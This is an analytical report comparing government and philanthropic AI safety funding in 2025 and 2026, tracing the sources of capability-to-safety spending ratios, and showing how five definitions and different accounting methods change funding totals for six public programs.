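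FAR.AI combines these activities in one organization. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* says the 2025 commitments will help it grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, and will also pay for a technical governance team, fellowships and more workshops. Most of the money seems to come from one grant. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, which reproduces the funder's record, lists the grant as $28.675 million over three years, or about $9.6 million a year. Counting the whole grant in 2025 would overstate that year's spending, just as counting Canada's five-year funding in a single year would.

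Excluding non-research spending from only the philanthropic total would be unfair, though. The history classifies $326 million of its itemized grants as fieldbuilding, its largest category, which includes the British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute.

### What the UK institute spends in a year

The UK's AI Security Institute is the largest government program on the list, and the UK publishes annual figures for it. In February 2026 the science ministry, DSIT (2026), put the institute's research and development budget at £69.0 million for the financial year from April 2025 to March 2026, £3 million more than its initial allocation. The institute's website gives £66 million per financial year, which matches the initial allocation.

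In May 2026 DSIT set the institute's research budget for 2026–27 at £60 million, a 13 percent cut that it attributes to the 2025 Spending Review. That review set research budgets for four years and included the £240 million that Osborne Clarke reports. Four years at £60 million come to £240 million, so that sum was probably the institute's ordinary budget for the whole period rather than extra money.

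DSIT's official series records no research spending by the institute in 2024–25, on the grounds that it was established at the start of 2025–26. But the institute had been testing AI models since 2023 under its earlier name, so its costs presumably appeared under another heading. An estimator who relied on the table would conclude that the UK's spending rose from zero to £69 million in a year.

Most of this money doesn't go out as grants. The AI Security Institute mentions more than £15 million in grant funding but doesn't say over how many years. Its £5 million Challenge Fund pays up to £200,000 per project for research on problems such as AI misuse, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The rest of the budget supports the institute's own work. By July 2026, the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30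 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT.

A total of grants should include only the part of the £69 million awarded as grants, which would make the UK a minor funder. But there is good reason to count the full amount in an estimate of research spending, because DSIT classifies the money as research and development under the OECD manual's definition, and the institute's staff study alignment, control and dangerous capabilities. Some staff also brief ministers and run the organization, but a philanthropic grant to a research nonprofit pays for similar overheads.

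In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, without saying over what period. Added to the existing £60 million, this would bring the yearly budget to £180 million if it all arrived in one year, or £90 million if it were spread evenly over four. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the £120 million to $161 million, or $1.34 to the pound, which is 7 percent above the rate in the history. The UK amounts below use the newer rate.

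### Safeguarded AI, Canada and Australia

Safeguarded AI is a program of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research. The program seeks mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely. Its £59 million budget is a commitment covering several years, and ARIA's commitments can far exceed its spending. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) says ARIA had committed £475 million across its programs by December 2025. According to DSIT's figures, however, ARIA spent only £31 million on research in 2024–25 and had a research budget of £183.7 million for the next year.

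ARIA's £183.7 million research budget can't be used as a safety figure either, because it also covers AI hardware, brain interfaces and other subjects. If ARIA spent the £59 million for Safeguarded AI evenly over four years, the program would cost about £15 million a year, or 8 percent of that budget. The true amount could be quite different. ARIA changed the direction of parts of the program during 2025–26 to strengthen "the technical foundations and tooling needed for future approaches".

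For Canada and Australia, dividing each commitment by its length gives a reasonable first estimate of annual spending. Canada committed C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million (about US$7.3 million) a year. Australia committed A$29.9 million over four years, or about US$4.9 million a year. New institutes tend to spend slowly at first, so these averages probably overstate spending in their early years.

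### The public share in 2025

A narrow estimate can count one year's budget for each government program that mainly concerns risks from advanced AI, dividing multi-year commitments equally across their years. The table includes the EU AI Office's full amount because the history gives no period for it. Financial years differ between countries, so "2025" means the financial year that overlaps most with calendar year 2025.

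| Program | One year's money |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | $92 million |
| Safeguarded AI | $20 million |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10 million |
| EU AI Office | $10 million |
| Canada's institute | $7 million |
| Australia's institute | $5 million |
| **Total** | **$144 million** |

The NSF and DARPA programs in the history don't appear because neither had new money in 2025. The $144 million is less than half of the $339 million in the history, although it covers nearly all the same institutions.

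A broad estimate adds trustworthy AI research that governments fund through general programs. NIST obligated about $28 million for AI research outside the Center in fiscal 2025. If the Federation of American Scientists' shares still held, NSF's computing directorate would have spent another $34 million to $52 million. Horizon Europe's contribution is the most uncertain. Applying the Federation's upper share of 15 percent to Horizon Europe's planned AI funding gives about $259 million, but on a strict reading, none of the January 2026 topics had trustworthiness as the main aim. The low broad estimate below therefore excludes Horizon Europe, and the high one includes the full $259 million.

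The philanthropic total also needs two versions, because the $508 million consists largely of commitments, while the government figures are yearly budgets. If all of Coefficient Giving's grants lasted two years and it paid them in equal yearly amounts, its spending in 2025 would be the average of its commitments for 2024 and 2025, or about $260 million. The total for all the philanthropies would then be $417 million.

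| What counts as government funding | Amount | Share, with philanthropic commitments counted in full | Share, with Coefficient Giving's grants spread over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | $144 million | 22% | 26% |
| Broad definition, low estimate | $206 million | 29% | 33% |
| Broad definition, high estimate | $483 million | 49% | 54% |

The narrow result would hold despite quite large errors. If Coefficient Giving's grants lasted three years instead of two, and its 2023 total was the $46 million that McAleese reports, the government share would rise to about 30 percent. If research alone were counted, governments would be ahead only if less than 28 percent of the philanthropic money went to research, and that assumes all the government money did.

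Missing government spending is a more serious concern. The history mentions institutes in Singapore, Germany and India but gives no amounts for them, and neither compilation has a figure for China. Also missing are classified testing and university salaries that support safety research without a project grant. Under the narrow definition, all of this would have to total about $364 million a year for governments to match philanthropists, which is two and a half times everything in the narrow table. The missing spending could be that large, but nothing in either compilation suggests it is.

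The result under the broad definition is much less secure. It leaves out trustworthy AI grants from national research councils, including those in the UK, Germany and China, and these grants could easily push the government share above half. It also leaves out foundations that pay for research on fairness or privacy, because the digest covers funders concerned mostly with advanced AI. Nobody has compiled these missing figures, so it isn't known whether governments or philanthropists pay more under this definition.

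### Why the gap may be wider in 2026

Philanthropic funding has grown much faster than government funding since these figures were compiled. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion for the year. One grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organization called Resolution, is twice the UK institute's planned research budget for 2026–27.

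The funders in the November digest expect to give about $1.85 billion in total in 2026, more than three times the 2025 total. Some of the forecasts are weak. In July, the copy of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) on the forum LessWrong forecast $350 million for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy. It got this figure by taking half a year's growth in a total on Longview's website and doubling it. By November the forecast was $200 million. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is also an estimate, and some of it would go to biosecurity and to research on how AI affects young people. According to Manifund, the foundation had not published a list of the grants as of November 1.

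With the same narrow list of programs, governments would provide about $132 million in 2026, or $293 million if the UK institute received its additional £120 million immediately. With $1.85 billion coming from philanthropies, governments would provide 7 to 14 percent of the combined total. Even if Coefficient Giving's $1 billion were the only philanthropic money, governments would provide 12 to 23 percent.

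These shares again compare philanthropic commitments with government budgets, and recipients will spend much of the money committed in 2026 in later years. For example, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. The philanthropic share of what researchers spend will probably rise more slowly in 2026 than the announcements suggest and stay high for some years afterwards.

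## Where the capability-to-safety ratios come from

Advocates of more safety funding often express the shortfall as a ratio of capability spending to safety spending. Published ratios run from about 100 to 1 up to 10,000 to 1. People attribute two of them, 2,000 to 1 and 10,000 to 1, to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Neither figure has been traced to its original source. The 10,000 to 1 ratio probably comes from dividing what companies spend on AI by what governments spend on safety research. Including philanthropic safety funding and counting government programs more fully would bring it below 200 to 1.

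### The ratios credited to Stuart Russell

In a podcast interview, Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, described "a 2,000-to-1 gap estimated by Stuart Russell" between money for making AI more powerful and money for making it "controllable, aligned, or safe" (The Singju Post, April 2026). Harris did not say when Russell made the estimate or whose spending it covered.

The ratio soon changed as others repeated it. Shortform's *AI Expert Warns* (2026), a summary of the interview, correctly reports $2,000 for power against $1 for safety, but puts this under a heading about AI's power growing "2000x Faster Than Safety Measures". Spending 2,000 times as much on something doesn't make it grow 2,000 times as fast. Summify, which summarizes recordings, describes the $1 as going to "AI safety research" in its notes on a conversation with Harris. That is narrower than Harris's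 wording in the April interview, which could also cover a company's security staff or a government's testing of models.

Russell has discussed the funding gap before legislators several times, though not in these terms. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (July 2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that eight organizations had raised $20 billion in three months to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every relevant respect. He took the figure from the investor Ian Hogarth and said it was about ten times NSF's entire budget for the same period. This compares private investment in AI with public funding for nearly all of basic science, so neither figure is safety spending. Russell also testified that foundations and private individuals funded most safety research, that NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program was small, and that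 "far more is needed".

That December, Russell repeated the NSF comparison in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), for a Senate forum on catastrophic risks, again without a capability-to-safety ratio. In *AI* (2024), a talk to safety researchers, he mentioned plans for trillion-dollar data centers and called for safety companies comparable in scale to the existing AI companies, but gave no ratio there either.

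*AI Governance Day*, an account of a 2024 event published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, includes a similar remark. According to the account, Russell wanted companies to do more safety research because the resources of universities and governments were "a drop in the bucket". His view is that safety is underfunded, but none of these documents includes an estimate of the gap.

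The July 2023 testimony and one outside figure can produce a ratio of 2,000 to 1, since Hogarth's $20 billion is exactly 2,000 times the $10 million a year that NSF planned to award for safe learning-enabled systems. Nothing shows that Russell or Harris did this calculation, and it would be a poor one because it compares three months of investment with a year of grants. A full year of investment at the same pace would have made the ratio 8,000 to 1.

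The two ratios credited to Russell, 10,000 to 1 and 2,000 to 1, are also hard to reconcile. If companies spend $100 billion on AI, the first implies $10 million for safety and the second implies $50 million. The higher ratio was on a web page last updated in December 2025, and Harris gave the lower one a few months later. Company spending was rising fast, so an updated ratio should have gone up unless it also counted more safety work. Russell may have given the two numbers years apart or counted different things, or someone may have misquoted one of them.

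### How to arrive at 10,000 to 1

The EA Crux Project's web page *Safety Research & Resources* attributes the 10,000-to-1 ratio to "Stuart Russell, UC Berkeley". The next line compares the more than $100 billion that companies spend on building AGI with about $10 million of public sector spending on safety research. The page is part of a largely machine-generated collection whose spending totals contradict one another.

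Dividing $100 billion by $10 million gives exactly 10,000, which is good but not conclusive evidence that the ratio started as this comparison. If it did, the ratio compares private money with public money and leaves out safety research funded by philanthropists and AI companies. The $10 million also looks like one program's budget, since the US AI Safety Institute's budget and a year of NSF's safety awards were each about that much.

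The same page gives reasons to doubt the ratio. It estimates worldwide safety funding at $250 million to $400 million a year, which would put the ratio between 250:1 and 400:1. Its figure of $160 million for government programs would put the ratio at 625:1. In a table on data quality, the page rates spending ratios "Low" because AI companies don't publish what they spend on safety. It still calls the disparity "stable", but gives no ratio for any earlier year.

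Another page in the collection, *Safety Spending at Scale*, puts the ratio at roughly 100:1 to 150:1. There the EA Crux Project divides the same $100 billion by $700 million to $1.25 billion of safety spending, which actually gives 80:1 to 143:1. It acknowledges that the result depends heavily on the definition of safety spending. The website's two ratios differ by a factor of about 100, and nearly all of the difference comes from the safety figure.

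The numerator, spending on capabilities, varies just as much. Fortune (2026) reported in February that analysts expected US capital expenditure on AI to exceed $600 billion that year. The table divides both $100 billion and $600 billion by several amounts of safety spending. The rows for governments use the narrow definition, and the last two rows include philanthropy but not companies' own safety teams.

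| What counts as safety spending | Amount | Ratio with $100 billion | Ratio with $600 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public research, according to the EA Crux Project | $10 million | 10,000 to 1 | 60,000 to 1 |
| Governments, 2025 | $144 million | 690 to 1 | 4,200 to 1 |
| Governments and philanthropists, 2025 | $561–652 million | 150–180 to 1 | 920–1,070 to 1 |
| Governments and philanthropists, 2026 forecast | About $2 billion | 50 to 1 | 300 to 1 |

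Only the bottom right figure in the table uses 2026 amounts for both sides of the ratio. It still compares American companies with safety funders worldwide, and many of the philanthropic commitments will pay for work in later years. Even so, 300 to 1 is more defensible for 2026 than 2,000 or 10,000 to 1.

The 300 to 1 ratio counts all capital expenditure as spending on capabilities, but much of the $600 billion goes to data centers, which companies use to run AI for customers as well as to train new models. If half of the $600 billion went to serving customers, a share chosen only for illustration, the ratio would fall to 150 to 1. The companies' safety researchers also use some of these machines, but no published figure shows how much they use.

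Other ratios are lower than those credited to Russell. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, a web page of AI statistics, gives a range from 200 to 1 up to 1,200 to 1 and adds that the ratio "depends on how you count". A podcast discussion of a 250-to-1 ratio raised the question of whether the safety figure covered only philanthropy. If it did, adding government money would lower the ratio modestly. Under the narrow definition, governments supplied 22 to 26 percent of combined philanthropic and government funding in 2025, and including them at that rate would reduce the ratio to between 185 and 195 to 1. Including companies' safety teams would lower it further.

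Comparing public spending on safety with other public spending on AI research gives different ratios again. The US government reported $4.19 billion for AI research in fiscal 2025. For each dollar that went to its AI testing center, about $420 went to other AI research. Under the broad definition, safety research at the center, the rest of NIST and NSF's computing directorate came to perhaps $72 million to $90 million, if the safety shares estimated by the Federation of American Scientists still held. The ratio would then be between about 46:1 and 57:1. These aren't strictly capability-to-safety ratios, because much of the $4.19 billion pays for medical and other applications of AI.

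Counting people instead of money also produces a much smaller gap. The EA Crux Project estimates that there are 50 to 100 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. If both this and the 10,000-to-1 spending ratio were right, each capabilities researcher would cost 100 to 200 times as much as each safety researcher. The cost of computing power could explain part of that difference. A good deal more of it probably arises because the headcount includes safety researchers paid by foundations and companies, while the $10 million excludes their pay.

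### The Belief-Consistency Letter

Another large ratio compares spending on the military with spending on AI safety. In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Lee argues that US policymakers who spend 8,000 times less on AI alignment than on the military must also believe that AI risk is 8,000 times smaller than military risk. Lee gets 8,000 by dividing a US military budget of about $800 billion by $0.1 billion for AI safety.

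Lee describes the numbers as American, but the $0.1 billion is the low end of an estimate of worldwide funding, most of it philanthropic. The same reference in the letter also mentions the US AI Safety Institute's $10 million budget, which would fit better and would make the ratio 80,000 to 1.

Lee assumes that military risk for a country like the United States is at most an 8 percent chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Dividing 8 percent by the ratio of 8,000 gives 0.001 percent, which Lee treats as the chance of an AI catastrophe implied by current budgets. The median forecasts in a 2023 report on a forecasting tournament were far higher, at 2.1 percent among superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records) and 12 percent among AI experts.

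Lee then asks how sure policymakers would have to be that these forecasters are wrong. Suppose there were a 0.05 percent chance that further study would persuade them the risk was at least 2 percent. That chance alone would add 0.001 percent (0.05 percent of 2 percent) to their risk estimate, which is the entire risk their budget implies. They would therefore need to be at least 99.95 percent certain that further study wouldn't persuade them.

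The table shows Lee's calculation repeated with other amounts for safety spending. The $27.5 million is public money for named US programs in fiscal 2024 and excludes NIST's other AI research.

| Safety figure | Military spending divided by safety spending | Implied chance of AI catastrophe | Certainty required |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million (worldwide, high) | 4,000 | 0.002% | 99.9% |
| $100 million (worldwide, low) | 8,000 | 0.001% | 99.95% |
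| $27.5 million (named US programs) | 29,000 | 0.0003% | 99.99% |
| $10 million (US AI Safety Institute) | 80,000 | 0.0001% | 99.995% |

Correcting the mistake therefore helps Lee's case. A broad definition of safety would bring the ratio back near 8,000, since $800 billion is about 9,000 to 11,000 times the $72 million to $90 million of US public funding. But the letter is a request for more alignment funding, so the narrow definition suits it better.

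Readers objected more to the premise than to the numbers. One called the premise a non sequitur, because the right ratio of spending on two problems need not match the ratio of their risks. Another argued that policymakers only have to believe that military spending is 8,000 times more helpful to their goals. In a democracy, the reader added, they don't need to believe even that, because past decisions and constituents' wishes can make one kind of spending much easier to agree on than another.

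Some algebra shows when the premise would hold. Suppose that raising spending on a risk by 1 percent lowers that risk by *e* percent. An extra dollar then lowers the risk by *e* × risk / spending. To reduce total risk as much as possible, a government should divide its money so that an extra dollar does equal good in both places, which means that

military spending / AI safety spending = (*e*₁ × military risk) / (*e*₂ × AI risk)

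where *e*₁ is the military value and *e*₂ the AI value. Spending should be proportional to risk, as Lee's premise requires, only if the two values are equal. Lee acknowledges this assumption in a footnote and defends it as reasonable. An exception would need a lopsided case, such as one in which 10 percent more spending cuts military risk by 10 percent but AI risk by only 0.1 percent.

Even that case wouldn't fully justify the 8,000-to-1 budget. If *e*₁ were 100 times as large as *e*₂, the budget would imply a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe instead of 0.001 percent, which is still about a twentieth of the superforecasters' median of 2.1 percent. To match that median, *e*₁ would have to be about 2,100 times *e*₂.

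A gap that wide is easier to believe when put in dollars. Ten percent of the military budget is $80 billion, while 10 percent of Lee's safety figure is $10 million, so equal values of *e* would mean that $10 million reduces AI risk by the same proportion as $80 billion reduces military risk. If $80 billion cut military risk by a tenth, a 2,100-fold difference in *e* would mean that $10 million cuts AI risk by about one part in 21,000. Someone could reasonably believe that, and so could accept the experts' forecasts without endorsing an 8,000-fold increase in concern about AI.

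Lee's main reply is that uncertainty about whether the money would help can't explain an 8,000-fold difference in spending. If there is a 50 percent chance that money reduces AI risk about as well as it reduces better-understood risks, and a 50 percent chance that it does nothing, its expected effect is still about half as large. The reply is valid, but it depends on the 50 percent figure. If the chance were 1 percent, the expected effect would be about one-hundredth as large.

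Another reader asked what the money would buy. Lee answered that a military facing drone swarms it couldn't yet defeat would keep spending on possible defenses instead of giving up. The reader replied that only concrete plans can be turned into a budget. Lee agreed and suggested paying for better network security at AI companies, grants for researchers, public education, and a reserve for the costs of an emergency shutdown. Lee conceded that the letter was unlikely to persuade politicians who had political reasons to oppose the spending.

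The letter makes a fair case that US spending on AI risk is hard to reconcile with expert forecasts. But it doesn't establish the 99.95 percent, which depends on a worldwide safety figure, a guess about military risk and an assumption about how well each kind of spending works.

### One third of research budgets

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. If the rest all went to capabilities, the capability-to-safety ratio would be at most 2 to 1. This ratio is a target based on the researchers' judgment of what the problem requires, not an estimate of current spending.

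The proposal includes ethical use, so the broad definition is the natural way to measure progress toward it. One third of the US government's $4.19 billion for AI research would be about $1.4 billion, or 16 to 19 times the $72 million to $90 million estimated above. At NSF's computing directorate, where the Federation found a trustworthy AI share of 10 to 15 percent, reaching one third would mean doubling or tripling that share. A funder that counted only work on advanced AI would need a much larger increase. In its 2025 policy memo, the Federation requested far less, 5 to 10 percent of agencies' AI research funds.

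Outsiders couldn't easily check whether companies met the target, because the companies disclose so little. Applying one third to the $600 billion of capital expenditure would give $200 billion, about 100 times what governments and philanthropists are expected to provide for safety in 2026. But the proposal concerned research budgets, and a data center that runs a chatbot for customers isn't mainly a research expense.

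The *Science* article also stated that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. This range is consistent with Georgetown's finding of about 2 percent, so it is reasonably well supported for papers published up to 2024.

The 1 to 3 percent figure does not support any of the spending ratios, but the EA Crux Project lists it under "Capabilities vs Safety Spending", three lines below 10,000 to 1. If it were a share of money, the ratio would be between 32 and 99 to 1, which differs from 10,000 to 1 by a factor of 100 or more.

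### When a rough ratio is good enough

The best argument for using these ratios is that many decisions don't require an accurate one. Stanford economist Charles Jones, who estimated how much it would be worth spending to reduce AI risk, makes this point about total spending. "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," he told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), but it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". If his model is right, more spending is needed whether the current figure is $100 million or $1 billion.

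Lee uses a rough ratio in a similar way to answer the worry that publicity about AI risk would mainly speed up AI development. Lee estimates alignment funding at $0.1 billion to $0.2 billion and capabilities funding at $200 billion to more than $600 billion. If the letter added $1 billion to both, alignment funding would rise to between 6 and 11 times its present level, and capabilities funding by half a percent at most. Even if the true amounts were $1 billion and $100 billion, alignment funding would double and capabilities funding would rise by only 1 percent. Lee's reasoning assumes that the letter would attract similar sums to both, but it doesn't depend on whether the ratio is 100 to 1 or 6,000 to 1.

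A rough ratio is much less useful for setting a budget. Halving the ratio by raising safety spending would mean doubling that spending, which would take another $10 million a year if the current figure were $10 million, but another $2 billion if it were $2 billion. The ratio also doesn't show whose spending it leaves out. A government might respond to a ratio of 10,000 to 1 by funding more safety research, although the ratio would be very different if it included the research that philanthropists already fund.

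More fundamentally, AI spending is hard to divide into capabilities and safety. In the 2024 talk, Russell called the idea of "making AI safe" a conceptual trap, because it assumes that someone builds an AI system first and others then try to make it safe. Russell would prefer systems that are safe by construction, as in aviation and nuclear power. An AI company that worked this way might have no separate safety budget, so an estimator who looked for one would record a very high capability-to-safety ratio even though the company was unusually careful. Shortform similarly objects that the usual figures may omit indirect spending on safety, such as internal audits and sound engineering.

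The ratios are least reliable as a measure of progress. Funding from governments and philanthropists under the narrow definition may roughly triple between 2025 and 2026, from about $650 million to $2 billion. If spending on capabilities quadrupled over the same period, the ratio would rise by a third, which would look like a setback for safety even though researchers had three times as much money.

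## One set of public programs counted under five definitions

The published estimates cover different funders, countries and years, so the gaps between them don't show how much depends on the definition of safety. Applying five definitions to the same programs shows this better. The six programs below were chosen as illustrations because the definitions give different results for most of them, so their totals can't be used to estimate overall government spending on safety.

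### The six programs and their yearly cost

Two of the six are single research projects. NSF's *Privacy Auditing Frameworks and Defenses for Machine Learning Models* records a grant of $632,430 to Pennsylvania State University, running from July 2025 to June 2030. It pays for research on models trained on tables of data, such as patient records or loan applications. An attacker can infer details of the training data by querying such a model repeatedly. The project will develop ways to audit models for this weakness, and Penn State says it will also develop "privacy-preserving defenses".

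The other project is AIXPERT, which Horizon Europe funds to make AI systems explain their decisions. It has 17 partners and runs from June 2025 to May 2028, according to *AIXPERT*, a page from ILSP, the Greek institute that coordinates it. The University of Groningen's *Christos Emmanouilidis receives funding for collaborative EU research project* (2025) gives a figure of €7.5 million, but the university's own *AIXPERT* page gives an overall budget of about €7.9 million. The lower figure is probably the EU's contribution, because Dham's *Explainable & Robust AI*, a presentation for applicants, gives a budget of €7.5 million per project for this type of grant. The higher figure may include partners' own money.

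Two more programs are DARPA's GARD, which defended AI systems against deceptive inputs, and ARIA's Safeguarded AI, which seeks mathematical guarantees of safe behavior. The US standards work on the list is NIST's AI research outside its testing center.

The sixth item is the UK AI Security Institute's testing of whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The institute publishes no separate budget for these tests. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the institute warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", so the tests could take up a large part of its money. The table uses an invented figure for their cost, a fifth of the institute's £60 million research budget for 2026–27.

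| Program | Amount | One year's money |
|---|---|---|
| NSF privacy grant | $632,430 over five years | $0.1 million |
| GARD | $10 million requested for fiscal 2024 | $10 million |
| UK cyberattack evaluations | A fifth of £60 million (assumed) | $16 million |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million over four years (assumed length) | $20 million |
| NIST's AI research outside the testing center | $45 million for fiscal 2026 | $45 million |
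| AIXPERT | €7.5 million over three years | $3 million |
| **Total** | | **$94 million** |

The last column shows multi-year sums as annual averages, converted at $1.34 to the pound and $1.08 to the euro. The figures represent a typical year of each program, not spending in the same calendar year. GARD's last budget request was for fiscal 2024, before the NSF grant and AIXPERT began.

### Which programs count

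The table uses five definitions: the Federation of American Scientists' four categories of trustworthy AI, the broad definition from the Georgetown observatory ETO, McAleese's narrow definition, the list of eight government programs in the July 2026 history, and the safety category used in the count of papers at three conferences.

ETO and the conference team wrote their rules for papers, each with a title, an abstract and a main subject. An asterisk marks the answers where one of these rules is applied to all the money in a larger program. The rules fit the NSF grant and AIXPERT better because each has a single project description, although the rules weren't designed to measure money.

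| Program | Federation of American Scientists | ETO | McAleese | 2026 history | Conference count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF privacy grant | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No |
| GARD | Yes | Yes* | Unclear | Yes | Unclear* |
| UK cyberattack evaluations | Unclear | Yes* | Yes | Yes | Yes* |
| Safeguarded AI | Yes | Yes* | Yes | Yes | Yes* |
| NIST's other AI research | Unclear | Yes* | No | No | No* |
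| AIXPERT | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Safeguarded AI is the only program that counts under all five definitions. Its research on guarantees of safe behavior fits the Federation's aim of making systems more reliable and ETO's inclusion of verification and control. The research is also relevant to advanced AI, as both narrow definitions require, and the program is on the history's list.

The Federation's category for projects that make AI systems "less privacy-invading" clearly covers the NSF privacy grant. It is harder to tell whether ETO's definition does. ETO's guidance excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, but the exclusion appears under the production of inputs such as training data, and work on inputs can count if it directly affects a deployed system's side effects. The grant funds a Penn State project that studies attacks on finished models, and a model that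 leaks medical details arguably has an adverse side effect.

A more theoretical grant would be easier to exclude. Ohio State University's *Bassily’s NSF CAREER award will enhance data privacy* (2022) describes a $500,060 grant to establish the mathematical limits of training models on private data. McAleese excludes privacy, the history lists only one NSF program, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and the conference team's 17 safety topics don't include privacy.

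**GARD.** The Federation's and ETO's definitions both include adversarial inputs, the subject of this program. McAleese's definition requires a focus on risks from advanced AI. DARPA's *GARD* describes small changes to an input that "deceive an ML classifier", a problem that also affects simple systems. But in practice, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* treats adversarial robustness as an area of AI safety. Its examples of the FTX Future Fund's grants include $30,000 for adversarial robustness prizes at a computer vision conference.

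The conference count has the same difficulty. It includes adversarial robustness as a safety topic, with 298 papers, but a paper must first qualify as work on advanced models or misalignment. The team found only 105 safety papers for 2020 to 2022, even though adversarial robustness was the largest topic among them. The language model therefore seems to have put much of the ordinary research on fooling classifiers in another category.

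**UK cyberattack evaluations.** The Federation's robustness and safety category includes identifying "potential risks and failure modes". A model that breaks into a network poses a risk, but if a user asked it to, it hasn't failed in the usual sense. It's unclear whether the Federation would have counted tests of this ability.

Hacking would be an adverse side effect under ETO's definition, which also covers testing and evaluation. Some of the AI Security Institute's work fits that definition less well. The institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, had cyber skills similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. That result is useful for policy, but it measures the pace of AI progress more than the safety of a particular system.

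Both narrow definitions fit the tests better. DSIT (2026), the institute's parent department, says the research shows that advanced AI is rapidly getting better at complex cyberattacks. McAleese counts an industry fund for similar evaluations, and the conference team includes tests of dangerous capabilities as a topic. The history lists the whole institute, so a literal reading would add about $80 million instead of $16 million. The totals below use $16 million under every definition so that each program's value stays the same.

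**NIST's other AI research.** The Federation would probably count reliability research as robustness. But NIST also measures performance, which is closer to the Federation's capabilities category, and security, for which the Federation has no category. The work might qualify under the Federation's looser count, which includes secondary aims.

ETO counts testing and evaluation, so most of this measurement research should qualify. But ETO's definition applies to a paper's main subject, and the $45 million budget covers work on many subjects. A proper count would include only the NIST projects that fit, so the full $45 million is an upper limit. McAleese's definition excludes the money because the work isn't aimed at advanced AI. The history includes the US AI Safety Institute's $10 million but not the rest of NIST. The conference team puts reliability in a separate category.

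**AIXPERT** counts under both broad definitions because they include explainability, and HaDEA (2026), the EU agency that manages the grant, presents it as a trustworthy AI project. CORDIS's *Building trustworthy, explainable and accountable AI across models* describes pilots in health care, recruitment, manufacturing, educational robotics and the creative industries. McAleese counts interpretability research aimed at advanced systems, but these pilots are ordinary uses of AI, so McAleese's definition excludes the project. The conference team's definition also excludes it, because the team separates explainable AI from safety. The history doesn't include AIXPERT either, since its only EU entry is the AI Office.

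CORDIS lists robotics as AIXPERT's only scientific field, so an estimator who searches only under the database's AI label would miss the project even if their definition includes it.

### The five totals

The table adds up one year's money for the programs that count under each rule, first without the unclear cases and then with all of them.

| Rule | Only "yes" | "Yes" and "unclear" |
|---|---|---|
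| Federation of American Scientists | $33 million | $94 million |
| ETO | $94 million | $94 million |
| McAleese | $36 million | $46 million |
| 2026 history | $46 million | $46 million |
| Conference count | $36 million | $46 million |

The largest total is just under three times the smallest without the unclear programs, and about twice the smallest with them. The Federation's definition is broad, but its total is the lowest in the first column because NIST and the cyberattack evaluations, worth $61 million together, are both unclear. Anyone using the Federation's categories would have to decide whether to count those two before publishing a total, and could easily defend either choice.

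NIST has the largest effect on the results. Without it, ETO's total would fall to $49 million, about 1.5 times the lowest total. If half of NIST's $45 million met ETO's definition, ETO's total would be $71 million, a little over twice the lowest.

The ratio of the largest total to the smallest also depends on the invented cost of the cyberattack evaluations. It would be nearly four to one if they cost almost nothing, and almost five to one if they used the institute's entire research budget.

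Including privacy research barely changes these totals, because the NSF grant is about 0.1 percent of the money. It would matter much more in a list of grants of similar size, or in a count of programs, where the grant would be one of six.

### The same definitions with different accounting

The next table uses the same definitions and counts only the "yes" answers, but changes how multi-year funding is counted. The full commitments include all five years of the NSF grant, all three years of AIXPERT and the full £59 million for Safeguarded AI. For the cyberattack evaluations, they include a fifth of the £240 million promised to the UK institute over four years. GARD and NIST are still counted at one year's funding because GARD's total cost is unknown and Congress funds NIST annually.

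| Rule | One year's money | Full commitments | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | $33 million | $98 million | 3.0 times |
| ETO | $94 million | $206 million | 2.2 times |
| McAleese | $36 million | $143 million | 4.0 times |
| 2026 history | $46 million | $153 million | 3.3 times |
| Conference count | $36 million | $143 million | 4.0 times |

For this set of programs, the accounting method usually affects the totals more than the definition does. Counting full commitments instead of yearly amounts multiplies the totals by between 2.2 and 4. Changing the definition multiplies them by at most 2.9 when yearly amounts are counted and 2.1 when full commitments are counted.

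ETO's total changes least because almost half of it is NIST's annual funding. McAleese's definition and the conference count include only two programs, both treated here as four-year commitments, so their totals increase fourfold. That increase depends partly on assuming that Safeguarded AI lasts four years. If it lasted three, the totals would increase about 3.4-fold.

Including GARD's earlier years would widen the gaps further. If the program had cost $10 million in each of the four years of Intel's contract, its full commitment would be $40 million. Counting commitments would then quadruple the history's total and nearly quadruple the Federation's.

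Even a single award, such as the NSF grant, can reasonably be counted at several values. The grant's estimated total is $632,430, of which NSF had obligated $379,224, or 60 percent, by June 2026. Spread evenly over the life of the grant, the total is about $127,000 a year. An estimator could reasonably use any of these amounts, but adding the full total to another agency's yearly budget would count the privacy project at about five times its yearly amount.

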